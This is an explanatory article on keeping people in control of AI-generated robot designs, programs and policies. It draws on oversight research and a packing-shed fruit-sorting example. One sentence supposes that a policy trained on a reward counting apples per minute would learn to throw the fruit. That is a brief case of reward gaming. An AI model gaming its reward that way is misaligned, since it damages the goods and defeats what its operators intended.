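# Human-in-the-loop generative robotics: keeping designers and operators in control of AI-assisted robot design and operation

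## What generative robotics automates and where a person can decide

Generative robotics uses AI models to produce robot bodies, programs, training objectives or live actions from a stated goal. A person writes what the robot should do, perhaps with a picture and a list of available motors, and software returns a design file, code, a trained behaviour or a stream of motor commands. Mechanical designers, programmers and control engineers have traditionally done this work by hand, and a designer who draws a bracket by hand has to look at it. When a model drafts the bracket, a person may never look at it unless someone deliberately arranges a review.

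A human-in-the-loop process waits for a person's decision before it continues. A human-on-the-loop process continues by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. If the person does nothing, because they are busy or did not notice, in-the-loop work halts while on-the-loop work continues. A decision point is a place in the process where a named person accepts, changes or rejects what the system proposes. That person may be a designer or an operator. A designer sets the goal for a robot and accepts its body, program or training. An operator supervises or helps the robot while it works. Either is a reviewer while judging a generated output.

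### A gripper and a program for sorting fruit

Suppose three people run a small packing shed. They own an ordinary robot arm without a gripper, and they want it to lift apples off a conveyor and lay them in trays by size. The apples measure 60 to 90 mm across and bruise if squeezed with more than about 10 newtons (all figures for the shed are illustrative). The team asks a generative system to design a 3D-printable gripper and write the program that moves the arm. One of them acts as designer, and another will be the operator once the arm is running.

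The case is invented but plausible. *RobotDesignGPT* (Sontakke, Kumar and Ha, 2026) cites a tomato-harvesting gripper that Stella and colleagues designed together with a language model.

### What the systems produce

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, design a small walking gorilla. They gave it a picture of the rough shape, descriptions of the tasks, computer-aided design (CAD) files and specifications for motors they could buy, and official examples of how those motors fit together. They found that the assembly examples helped the model work out how motors, links and screws connect. Without them, it might have put parts wherever they looked plausible. The model returned the design as editable CAD parts, printable shapes, and a simulation model that lists the links and joints.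 The gorilla has eight motors, two per limb. The design still had faults, which the researchers corrected by hand before printing the robot.

A program is a list of explicit instructions, such as "wait for the sensor, move above the apple, close the fingers, lift", which a trained person can read line by line. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns plain-language requests into programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots. The system first searches ABB's manual and 106 validated examples from a vehicle manufacturer for relevant passages, which a language model uses to write the code. The code then runs in RobotStudio, ABB's simulator. If the run fails, the system sends the error log, joint readings and object positions back to the language model, which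 revises the program.

A policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. It does the same job as a program but is much harder to read. The gorilla's policy is a neural network that runs fifty times a second. It takes in the joint angles and speeds, the direction of gravity, the commanded walking speed and its own previous output, and returns a target position for each joint. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, adjusts the network to raise a score, and the formula for that score is the reward function. A person can influence the policy only through that function and whatever else shapes the training. If the packing shed trained a policy with a reward that counted apples per minute but left out bruising, the arm could easily learn to throw the fruit.

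Li and colleagues automate this step too, with a framework called RoboForge. An AI agent drafts a reference motion, chooses reward terms for following it, trains the policy, and inspects the simulated result. It can then revise the motion, the reward or both, with at most three training runs per task. The agent changed its reference motion in 11 of 19 tasks. In one of these, the request was for a high-stepping walk, and the agent began with a diagonal trot that kept two feet in the air at once. The rear legs kept collapsing, so it switched to a gait that lifts one foot at a time. Both gaits satisfied the request. A designer who preferred one would have had to specify it at the start or have a chance to choose during the loop.

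A person cannot review live actions in advance, because the model produces them while the robot moves. These actions usually come from a vision-language-action model, which The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes as turning what a robot sees and hears into motor commands. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) describes that system as Google DeepMind's most capable model of this kind. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that the platform uses one model to analyse the instructions and camera video and plan the actions, and another to generate the movement commands.

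Its best-documented trial resembles the packing shed's job. Humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz took car parts out of shared bins and laid them in trays in the order the assembly line needed. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports Google's own figure of a 96% success rate without human help. If a success means one part correctly placed, that is 40 failures per thousand parts, and a DeepMind director told reporters that closing the remaining gap would be hard. The success rate was lower for less repetitive work, at least with the previous version. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists 74.2% for general pick-and-place with a gripper, also from DeepMind's own tests.

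### Where a person can decide

A project that runs from a first request to a working robot passes at least five places where a person can hold the decision.

| Decision point | What the person decides | At the packing shed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the robot is for and what it must not do | Sort apples by size; squeeze with less than 10 newtons |
| Choice of design | Which candidate to develop further | Two padded fingers or three |
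| Release to fabrication | Whether to spend time and material on building it | Print the fingers and order the motor |
| Release to the robot | Whether a program or policy may move real hardware | Load the sorting program onto the arm |
| Intervention during work | Whether to correct or take over a running robot | Stop the arm when apples pile up at a tray |

Picking a design and releasing a program suit a human-in-the-loop arrangement because the process can wait overnight for someone to decide. Intervention is mostly on-the-loop because no operator can approve each output of a policy that issues fifty a second. The operator can instead approve something coarser, such as the next task, or approve nothing and step in only when the robot needs stopping.

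In the process Zhou and colleagues describe, people made many of their decisions before the language model produced anything. Before the experiments, people prepared the simulated station, tools, signal wiring and coordinate frames, and the authors selected the manuals and code examples and wrote the prompts and task descriptions. During the experiments, a person started each task, chose when to run a candidate correction, and confirmed the final result. The authors report that nobody edited the code line by line between starting a task and confirming its result. They claim the process reduces manual debugging, but say it is not fully autonomous engineering.

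The decisions also depend on one another, and the body is the awkward one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, a survey of methods that design body and controller together, write the dependence as one optimisation nested inside another. With $\omega$ for the body, $\pi$ for the policy and $R$ for the score on the task, the problem is

$$\omega^* = \arg\max_{\omega} R(\pi^*_{\omega}, \omega), \qquad \pi^*_{\omega} = \arg\max_{\pi} R(\pi, \omega).$$

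The right-hand part finds the best policy for one body, and the left-hand part compares bodies, each with its own best policy. So judging a body fairly typically requires a policy trained for that body, and according to the survey, even minor changes to the body can invalidate a policy. Programs have the same weakness in a milder form. If the packing shed's designer lengthens the fingers by 15 mm after approving the program, the approval applies only to the old gripper, and the program has to be released to the robot again.

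### Deciding without analysing

Signing off at each of those five points is not enough to put a person in control, because deciding is only part of the work that leads to an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A system's designers can automate each function to a different degree. For example, a thermometer with an alarm automates the gathering and some of the analysis, and leaves the rest to whoever hears the alarm.

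Before the robot at the packing shed receives a program, the simulator records positions and contacts (gathering). Software compares them with the limits and prints "no collisions, 100 of 100 apples placed" (analysing). The designer reads that line and presses accept (deciding), and the program loads onto the arm (acting). The designer still makes the decision, but the software does the analysis. If every simulated apple were 75 mm across, the software would print the same line, and the designer would have no reason to reject the program.

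Similarly, in the work of Zhou and colleagues, software determined whether a box had left the suction cup by testing whether the box still moved with the tool and whether it had settled near its expected place on the pallet. A person confirmed the final results from such outputs and from screenshots. The rule is sensible, but a person who relies on its result can catch only the errors the rule would catch, plus any visible in the screenshots. To take back some of the analysis, a person has to do a check that is independent of the report, such as testing with a 60 mm apple that the test set left out.

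With generated designs, a person or a computer has to produce the options before anyone can choose one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* treats generating options as a separate function. In its experiment, thirty people worked on a simulated control task in which the computer took over different combinations of monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the action. When it failed, recovery was worse if people had been taken out of that part of the task. A simulated task with thirty people is weak evidence about robot cells, but the result suggests that "the operator can always step in" needs testing before anyone relies on it.

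An automatic check is a test that software runs on a generated output, such as a collision test in simulation. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer or an automatic check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that either one flags. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 generated programs, 10 of them faulty, and flags 7 of the faulty ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones. The catch rate is 70% and the false alarm rate is 10%, but 9 of the 16 flags are mistaken. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. One would expect it to lower the catch rate most where the machine has supplied the analysis as well as the design.

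### Why a behaviour can pass in simulation and fail on the robot

A simulator is software that computes how a robot and the objects around it would move. It advances time in small steps and calculates positions, forces and contacts at each one. For the gorilla, Li and colleagues used steps of two thousandths of a second. Simulation is inexpensive, damages no hardware, and exposes faults that reading the code would not reveal. One program from Zhou and colleagues took a release height suited to a box 100 mm tall and reused it for a box 200 mm tall. The code was valid and the arm could reach every target, but the tool tip ended up 60 mm below the top of the taller box, and the suction cup did not release the box. Running the program in the simulator exposed this fault, which a structural check of the code had missed.

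Still, a simulator contains only what people put into it. By default, Li and colleagues trained on a perfectly flat floor with fixed friction. They added no noise to the sensor readings of their motion-tracking policies, did not push the robot, and did not shift its centre of mass. Individual tasks could change these settings. Real floors slope, real joints have play in them, and a policy trained with only one value of friction has had no chance to learn to handle others. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News, so commands reach the robot after a delay that a simulation may not include.

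Policies trained in simulation can still work on a physical robot. Li and colleagues transferred their walking and waving policies directly to the printed gorilla, which then walked and waved. They report no success rate for the hardware demonstration, so it shows that transfer is possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it is. Zhou and colleagues did not test on hardware. Building simulations from real measurements is one way to narrow the gap between simulation and hardware. UA.News reports that DeepMind did this with its Gemini 4 Argon model, which created thousands of simulations from real camera data.

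In the packing shed, a pass from the simulator deserves a good deal of trust on whether the arm can reach the far tray, but not much on whether the fingers can hold a wet apple. Reach depends on geometry and joint limits, which industrial simulators reproduce well. Grip depends on friction and softness, and somebody on the team had to enter a guess for both.

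## Which decisions to leave with a person, and why

One reason to make a generative system wait for a person is that the person may know something the team doesn't. For example, someone who has packed wet apples for years could correct the team's guess about friction. Three other reasons are common: some harm is permanent, somebody has to answer for what the robot does, and designers who only carry out a model's plans lose skill and authorship. Each reason depends on assumptions that can be wrong, and research on people overseeing machines suggests that they are wrong more often than one would hope.

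### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The team at the packing shed specified the size of the apples and the maximum grip force. It didn't mention that a worker hoses down the line every evening, or that the buyer rejects apples without stems. A generated gripper could meet the written request and still have foam pads that stay wet all night and a palm that snaps off stems. The designer would probably notice the problem with the foam in the drawing, and the broken stems after the gripper had handled a few apples.

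This argument works only if the request leaves out something that matters, the output makes the omission visible, and the person recognises it on seeing it. The foam pads meet all three conditions. A learned policy doesn't make the omission visible, because nobody can tell from a neural network's weights that the arm will snap stems. The designer would have to watch the arm pick fruit to find out.

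People often discover a requirement only when a design breaks it, and some preferences form only when there are two options to compare, as with the gorilla's two gaits. A team therefore often can't write a complete request in advance. Once requirements such as "pads dry overnight" and "stems stay on" are on the list, software can test every later design against them, as thoroughly on the fiftieth design as on the first. So a person's judgement is most useful on the first few designs of a new kind, and less useful as the written list fills up.

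### Harm that nobody can undo

A poor drawing costs a few minutes, while an arm that hits someone may injure them for life. Waiting for a person looks cheap by comparison, but only if that person would catch a useful share of the faults. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are still faulty after the automatic checks, $c$ the reviewer's catch rate, $L$ the loss from a faulty output, and $k$ the cost of one review, including delay and false alarms. Review pays for itself when

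$$p \, c \, L > k.$$

Suppose one program in 200 is still faulty after simulation, the reviewer catches 40% of those, and a crash costs $5,000 in repairs. A review then saves $10 on average. Ten minutes of the designer's time at $30 an hour costs $5, so the review is worth doing. At a catch rate of 10%, it saves only $2.50, which is less than it costs. If the worst outcome is a spilled $20 tray of apples, neither catch rate justifies the review. Injuries are hard to price, but however severe the possible injury, a review can't prevent it if the reviewer doesn't catch the fault.

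The risk of permanent harm is also a reason for a safeguard, but a person may react too slowly to provide it. For example, a robot arm can trap a hand before an operator finds the stop button. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) sorts failures by how much time they leave to respond. She recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and inexpensive. An operator can shut the process down by hand if it can run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. Failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that they should not build the process.

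### Someone to answer for the result

When a robot injures someone or ruins a day's fruit, the people affected can reasonably expect an explanation and a remedy. A language model cannot pay compensation or lose a licence. Having a named person make the decision gives those affected somebody to ask, apart from any duties the law imposes. But this argument assumes that the person could have understood the model's output and refused it, since otherwise they would be blamed for something they did not control.

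Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this assumption usually fails in government. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Of these, 23 are proposed or enacted laws, eight are guidance, and ten concern two controversial risk-assessment tools in the United States. In a typical case, a judge decides whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

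Green concludes from research on how people use algorithmic advice that they cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can shift responsibility to the junior official who made the final decision. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports another practical problem he has pointed out, which is that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review.

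His evidence about people's abilities applies only partly to robots. A judge who detains a defendant never learns what that defendant would have done if released, whereas a designer can put an apple in the gripper and check it for bruises two days later. People who review robots therefore have a better chance of learning to judge well. The point about blame still applies fully. If the shed's owner expects the operator to approve sixty program changes in a shift, the operator will be blamed for the one that wrecks the arm.

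Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but he would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using the system. A packing shed has no public to consult, but its owner can still be accountable for choosing the system and giving the reviewer enough time. The reviewer is then accountable only for faults they had a fair chance to see.

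### Skill, authorship and the limits of checking

*How can LLMs transform the robotic design process?* (Stella, Della Santina and Hughes, 2023) uses a tomato gripper to study how a designer's role changes when working with a language model. The designer began by asking ChatGPT what challenges humanity faces, chose a direction from the answers, and kept narrowing it in conversation until they settled on a harvesting gripper. ChatGPT also supplied facts outside an engineer's usual training, such as which crop would be most valuable to automate. It then suggested silicone or rubber, a rounded shape slightly larger than a tomato, a motor, and Python code to drive it. The designer improved the code, finished the CAD model, built the gripper and tried it on tomatoes.

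They describe three ways for a person and a model to share such work. At one extreme, the model is the inventor, and the person follows its suggestions blindly and handles the construction. This lets people without specialist training build robots. In a more balanced arrangement, the two explore the problem together, and the model contributes knowledge from fields the person has never studied. In the third, the model acts as a funnel, meaning that the person remains the inventor and uses it for debugging, troubleshooting and selecting methods. The person then stays within their own expertise and can judge the model's answers critically.

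Stella and colleagues' main warning is about joint exploration. People usually learn outward from what they already know, so they can test each new fact against familiar ones. A language model lets a designer jump straight to an isolated patch of a distant field. In doing so, the designer crosses what they call the "self-check limit" and can no longer tell a right answer from a wrong one, even though this is where the model's help is most valuable.

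At the shed, the designer can judge the padding from experience but may not know whether the suggested motor is strong enough. They could ask an engineer, or turn the question into one they can answer by hanging a 300 g weight (roughly a 90 mm apple) from the gripper's closed fingers and seeing whether the grip holds. This test covers less than an engineer's calculation would, since it does not show whether the motor overheats after six hours.

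The concern about skill and authorship starts from the same division of labour. Stella and colleagues suggest that if language models take over the high-level thinking, people may move into more technical jobs. In 2023 people still had plenty of technical work, because language models could not yet produce a complete CAD model. Li and colleagues showed with their gorilla that models can now do much of that work too, so more of what remains for people is choosing and checking.

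In *Directing the Robot*, Deja, Caluya and colleagues (2026) argue that people should keep what they call interpretive control. A person would decide what a robot's movement should convey and keep revising it, while AI worked out the motor commands. They compare this role to a director of photography choosing colour and camera angles. They would evaluate such systems by whether people feel that they are the authors of the result, as well as by speed and error rates. Their examples come mostly from performance and teaching, where authorship matters more than it does for a gripper that only its operators will see.

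Skill matters everywhere, because a designer who loses it also loses the ability to review. But a decision point does little to preserve it. According to Bainbridge, people develop the knowledge needed to handle unusual situations only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Pressing "accept" on forty grippers gives a designer hardly any practice or feedback. To stay competent, the designer has to design some grippers by hand, or at least predict how a generated one will fail before running the test. The shed's team never knew how to design grippers, so the generator helps them and they have no design skill yet to lose.

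The evidence on authorship and skill is thin. Stella and colleagues present one case without a comparison group, and Deja and colleagues present a position paper without experiments. Both papers usefully describe how people might work with these systems, but neither is enough to estimate how fast a designer's skill fades or how much authorship improves a robot.

### What automation leaves to people

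Bainbridge made the longest-standing case against relying on a human supervisor. She wrote about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits, and drew on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own. She observed that engineers who regard operators as unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is often to watch for rare faults and take over when one appears.

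People are bad at watching a display where little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on one for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log is a traditional remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is also hard because manual skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent a year monitoring may overcorrect and make the process oscillate around its target. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone responding to an alarm does not have that time.

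She also calls monitoring a computer's decisions an impossible task. When decisions can be fully specified, a computer can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can, so the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting the computer's decisions.

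These arguments are strong reasons not to expect one person to watch a reliable robot arm all day and step in once a month. They are weaker objections to design review, where nobody has to act in seconds. Bainbridge ends by saying that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But design reviewers face the same impossible task when they have to approve calculations they could not have done themselves.

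Review also slows the work. Software that needs twenty minutes for each revision of a gripper can finish ten in an afternoon, but those ten take two working weeks if each has to wait for a designer who looks once every morning. Checking can also lower performance. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators did worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer too. Deja and colleagues see a similar danger in disaster response, where delay can undermine people's intuition and accountability. For the gripper, the team can avoid most of the delay by letting the software revise freely and asking the designer to decide only before an expensive step.

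### When a person makes a good system worse

Even if review took no time, it could make the outcome worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

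| Comparison | Pooled $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, on tasks of choosing among options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
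| The same, on tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The comparison with people alone showed signs of publication bias, so 0.64 may be too high.

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the pattern. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with AI 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. When classifying birds, people alone reached 81% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. Across the experiments, showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference, so adding a paragraph of reasons above the "accept" button is unlikely to fix a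 weak review process.

For the packing shed, the comparison has to be made separately for each task. Software is probably better at finding collisions between the arm and the conveyor, and a designer who overrules it by eye will usually be wrong. The packers are probably better at recognising a bruise that a buyer will reject. As models improve, AI will outperform people on more tasks, and if the pattern holds, adding a person will lower accuracy on more of them. The results for creative work also suggest that a designer who helps shape a gripper may contribute more than one who picks from a finished set, but the average for creative work comes from only 34 results, and its interval includes zero.

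An obvious response is to give each partner the parts of the task it does better, rather than have both make the same decision. Only three of the experiments tried this. Their average effect was positive ($g = 0.22$), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work this way helps or hurts.

The meta-analysis is not conclusive evidence about robots. It covers only tasks that people and AI could each do alone, which excludes producing a neural-network policy that no person could write by hand. Its results also varied enormously between experiments, and most of the measures treated all errors as equally or nearly equally serious. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may still make sense to include a person who lowers average performance if that person prevents rare and very serious errors. In the earlier inequality, a small $c$ can be enough when $L$ is very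 large.

### A vendor's case for keeping the supervisor

Some companies present human supervision as a lasting part of the product. Erik Nieves, chief executive of the warehouse-robot company Plus One Robotics, was asked about the long term in an interview with Robotics & Automation News (2025). He described one person supervising several robots and stepping in only for exceptions, which he said reduces physical strain, creates better jobs and raises productivity.

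Plus One Robotics' *The Missing Middle* explains the business reasoning for making one remote "crew chief" responsible for many robots. A conventional industrial robot multiplies a worker's output but does only what it is programmed to do, while a surgical robot is flexible but needs its own surgeon. Plus One places its product between the two. The company sells this arrangement, so its claims about productivity and job quality need independent support.

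Nieves describes people handling only the exceptions, which is close to the arrangement that worried Bainbridge. Having one person cover many robots partly addresses her concern. She notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work. A crew chief covering twenty robots might handle an exception every few minutes, while a person beside a single good robot might wait all day. The crew chief would stay alert and in practice, at least on common faults. But they would still come to each problem without having followed what that robot was doing, and unusual faults would be just as unfamiliar.

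### Four questions for each decision

These arguments favour a person for some decisions and software for others, so a team has to consider each decision separately. It can sort most of them by asking four questions. These questions are a working rule drawn from the arguments above and have not been tested in a trial.

1. **Can somebody undo the step?** If so, and cheaply, let the process continue and have a person look at the results afterwards.
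2. **Can software test it?** Let the software block anything that fails a reliable test, and don't ask a person to repeat the test by eye. Give the person whatever the test leaves out.
3. **Does the person have the information and the skill?** If not, supply them, with a physical trial or an outside expert. Otherwise choose someone else, because approval from a person who cannot judge adds delay and a scapegoat.
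4. **Is there time?** With hours or days, the process can wait. With seconds, a person has to set the rule in advance and a machine has to carry it out.

The fruit-sorting project gives different answers at each of its decision points.

| Decision | Can somebody undo it? | Can software test it? | Information and skill? | Time? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the squeeze limit at 10 newtons | Not after bruised fruit has shipped | Only whether the arm obeys the limit | Yes, after squeezing some apples and waiting two days | Days | The team, before design starts |
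| Use two padded fingers or three | Yes, until production | Reach, but not cleaning or wet grip | Yes, with a trial print | Days | The designer |
| Print the fingers and order the motor | Fingers yes, motor no | Size and fit; motor strength in part | Fingers yes, motor no | Days | Software prints; an engineer approves the motor |
| Load the sorting program | Not after a collision | Reach and collisions, but not bruising | Yes, after watching a slow run | Hours | The designer, once the software tests pass |
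| Stop the arm when apples pile up | Yes, by restarting it | Yes, with a camera over the tray | Yes, if the operator is looking | Seconds | Software stops it; the operator restarts it |

Printing the fingers and ordering the motor should be treated as separate decisions. The printer can start without anyone's approval, because a bad set of fingers wastes only a few dollars of plastic and one night, and the designer learns more from holding them than from studying the drawing. The motor is expensive, the supplier may not take it back, and the designer can't check the choice alone. Having the designer sign the order would add a person's approval but not the knowledge needed to judge the motor.

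The operator can recognize a pile of apples but may be looking elsewhere, so software decides when to stop the arm. An unnecessary stop wastes only a minute, so the camera can be oversensitive. A person decides when to restart the arm, because someone has to find out why the apples piled up and whether a hand is still in the tray, and the arm can wait while they do. If pile-ups are rare, the operator will be out of practice when one happens. For such cases, Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if management rejects that idea.

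## Steering the generator and choosing among its designs

The packing shed's designer chooses between a gripper with two padded fingers and one with three, but a generator could have produced thousands of others. Designers can influence which designs it produces without drawing anything, by stating constraints, commenting on drafts, or correcting the equations that software uses to compare designs. They then choose among the results, which people do less reliably than one might expect.

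### Constraints and comments

The simplest way to steer the generator is to put limits in the prompt. RobotDesignGPT turns an animal's name and an optional picture into a jointed robot model, and the name alone leaves much of the design open. A spider needs eight legs, but each leg could have two, three or more links. Extra links look more realistic but often lead to invalid designs, so Sontakke and colleagues use the prompt to limit the number of parts and links and to state any symmetry they want.

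A model's output can violate a limit stated in the prompt, so building important limits into the surrounding software is safer. When Sontakke and colleagues asked their model for the exact position of a joint, the parts often overlapped or had gaps between them. They now ask it only for the direction the next part should grow in, and ordinary code calculates where a line in that direction meets the surface of the previous part.

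*Text to Robotic Assembly of Multi Component Objects using 3D Generative AI* (Kyaw, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to furniture that a robot arm assembles from prefabricated parts. A person types "make me a chair", a generative model produces a 3D shape, and software converts the shape into a frame. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses text and images to identify the parts that need a flat panel, such as the seat and backrest, and match them to numbered faces on a picture of the frame. The software leaves the numbers off faces that the arm might not reach, so the model can't select those faces. At the shed, the designer could ask for a "gentle" gripper, but it would be more reliable to delete from the parts catalogue every motor unit that can squeeze harder than 10 newtons.

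Comments are useful once there is a draft. In the furniture system, a person can reply "I want panels on the seat", and the model returns a new list of faces. Sontakke and colleagues allowed up to three comments per robot, such as "make the legs shorter", and used 2.15 on average. They asked 44 people how closely ten of the robots resembled the real animals. Comments raised the ratings significantly, but a better likeness doesn't mean a robot walks better.

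Kyaw and colleagues also ran a user study with 32 people and five objects. Participants saw panels placed by the model, by a rule that covered every upward-facing surface, and at random, and ticked every version they found acceptable. On average, 90.6% accepted the model's version, 59.4% the rule's and 2.5% the random one. Everyone accepted both the model's and the rule's versions of the table and the shelf. The difference came from the other objects, especially the chair, where 97% accepted the model's version and 19% the rule's. MIT's *Robot, make me a chair* states that more than 90% of participants preferred the system's objects. This overstates the result, because participants could accept several versions of the same object.

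Some participants in the study asked for a panel on the seat but not the backrest, or on only the bottom two tiers of the shelf. These requests show why people might want to comment on designs, since even a more capable model could not have predicted them. The study didn't measure whether comments improved the designs.

### Correcting the equations before software optimises

Correcting an equation in an engineering model changes every design that software produces from the model, rather than the single draft that a comment would change. Such a model is a list of equations and limits that describe how a robot's parts work together. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) had the language model GPT-5.5 write one engineering model for a quadcopter (a drone with four propellers) and another for a wheeled line-following robot.

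GPT-5.5 receives the requirements and a list of the properties in the parts catalogues, such as mass, price and voltage. It writes equations that connect them, limits that the robot must meet, and goals such as low cost and high payload. A designer corrects these by hand or asks GPT-5.5 for changes. A solver, a conventional program that searches combinations systematically, then chooses the parts. The quadcopter has more than 77 billion possible combinations. The solver returns the Pareto-optimal ones, those that cannot improve on one goal without getting worse on another. These designs are optimal according to the equations, but the real robot may behave differently.

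Flight time shows what a designer can inspect in such a model. The quadcopter has to stay up for ten minutes:

$$t_f = \frac{\alpha \, B_C B_V}{P_h + P_a} \geq 600 \text{ s}.$$

Here $B_C$ and $B_V$ are the battery's capacity and voltage, $P_h$ is the power needed to hover, and $P_a$ is a fixed extra 5 watts. The factor $\alpha$ is the share of the battery's energy that the drone can use, which the model sets at 0.80. A drone that flies for 500 seconds under this assumption fails, but it would fly for 625 seconds and pass if $\alpha$ were 1. A finished parts list includes the battery but not the 80% assumption, so a reviewer who sees only the list can't question it.

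Assumptions like this one changed the results considerably. An expert independently wrote a model of the line-following robot that counted all of the battery's listed energy. Only 7 of the 34 best designs from the GPT-assisted model met the expert's limits, and only 29 of the expert's 69 best designs were confirmed to meet the GPT-assisted model's limits. Wilhelm and colleagues treat neither model as the truth. Battery endurance was the largest source of disagreement, so a team could settle much of the dispute by measuring how long a battery lasts.

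Revising the GPT-assisted model had a similar effect. The designer added drag at the rear contact point, chose more conservative constants, and included observations from physical robots. Of the 43 best designs from an early version, 19 broke a limit in the final version. The other 24 were still feasible, but the final version produced better ones.

Wilhelm and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to choose the parts directly, in 30 trials. None of the resulting designs could be confirmed as feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one limit, and the other seven couldn't be fully checked because catalogue data was missing. However, the limits came from the final engineering model, which GPT-5.5 hadn't been given, and breaking one doesn't prove that a robot wouldn't work. For the line-following robot, 34 of the expert's 69 designs also failed this check, though that is a lower rate than GPT-5.5's 14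 out of 15.

For the shed's gripper, the most important equation would concern friction. Two fingers that each press with force $N$ can hold an apple of mass $m$ if $2\mu N \geq mg$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. A 300 g apple weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the language model assumes $\mu = 0.5$ for dry foam, each finger needs to press with about 3 newtons. If wet foam has a $\mu$ of 0.15, each needs 9.8 newtons while the arm is still, which is almost enough to bruise the apple. Someone who has packed wet apples can question the 0.5 even if they can't derive the equation. The motor equations would still be beyond what Stella and colleagues call the self-check limit, so the engineer who approves the motor should read those.

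### Picking from a set of drones

When a solver returns 34 good designs, someone has to choose one. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, tested how well people make this kind of choice. They recruited 156 students at a US university, 29 of them drone hobbyists or pilots and 127 taking an engineering design course. Each participant picked the best AI-generated drone for each of three imaginary jobs, such as monitoring wildfires with at least 10 kg of equipment.

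For the three jobs, participants chose from sets of 2, 8 and 16 drones. They used three displays for each set: interactive 3D pictures, performance figures in a table and a radar chart, and both together. To identify the best drone, the researchers simulated all of them and counted four measures equally: hover time, maximum lift, effective lift (maximum lift minus the drone's own weight) and cost. The best drone was the one closest to an imaginary drone with the best value on every measure and furthest from one with the worst value on every measure.

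| Share who picked the best drone | 2 options | 8 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 10.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Figures only | 96.9% | 47.5% | 41.3% |
| Both | 63.8% | 30.0% | 24.4% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

The percentages combine both groups and imply 160 responses rather than 156, a difference too small to affect the pattern. People made the best choices in every set when they saw only numbers, and adding pictures made their choices worse. With pictures alone, they did much worse than chance because they favoured symmetrical drones whose propellers were all level with the body, and none of the three winners looked like that. In the set of two, 89% chose the conventional drone from the pictures. With only numbers, 155 responses favoured the odd-looking winner, but 55 of those changed to the conventional drone when the pictures were shown again.

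Some participants trusted the numbers, including one who wrote that "even though A looks strange, it outperforms B in every metric". Another doubted that the drone with the best statistics would work in real life. The experiment can't show which attitude was wiser, because the simulated figures defined the right answer and nobody flew the drones. Xu and colleagues had also told participants to consider factors the simulation might have missed, and acknowledge that a picture may reveal something useful, such as how easy a drone is to service.

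The published data also give reason for doubt. The winning drone in the set of 16 has a listed maximum lift of 241 kg, but its maximum thrust is about 1,000 newtons, enough to hold up only 102 kg. Unless the two figures describe different conditions, at least one is wrong. A participant who doubted that an 11 kg drone could lift 241 kg would have lost a point for it.

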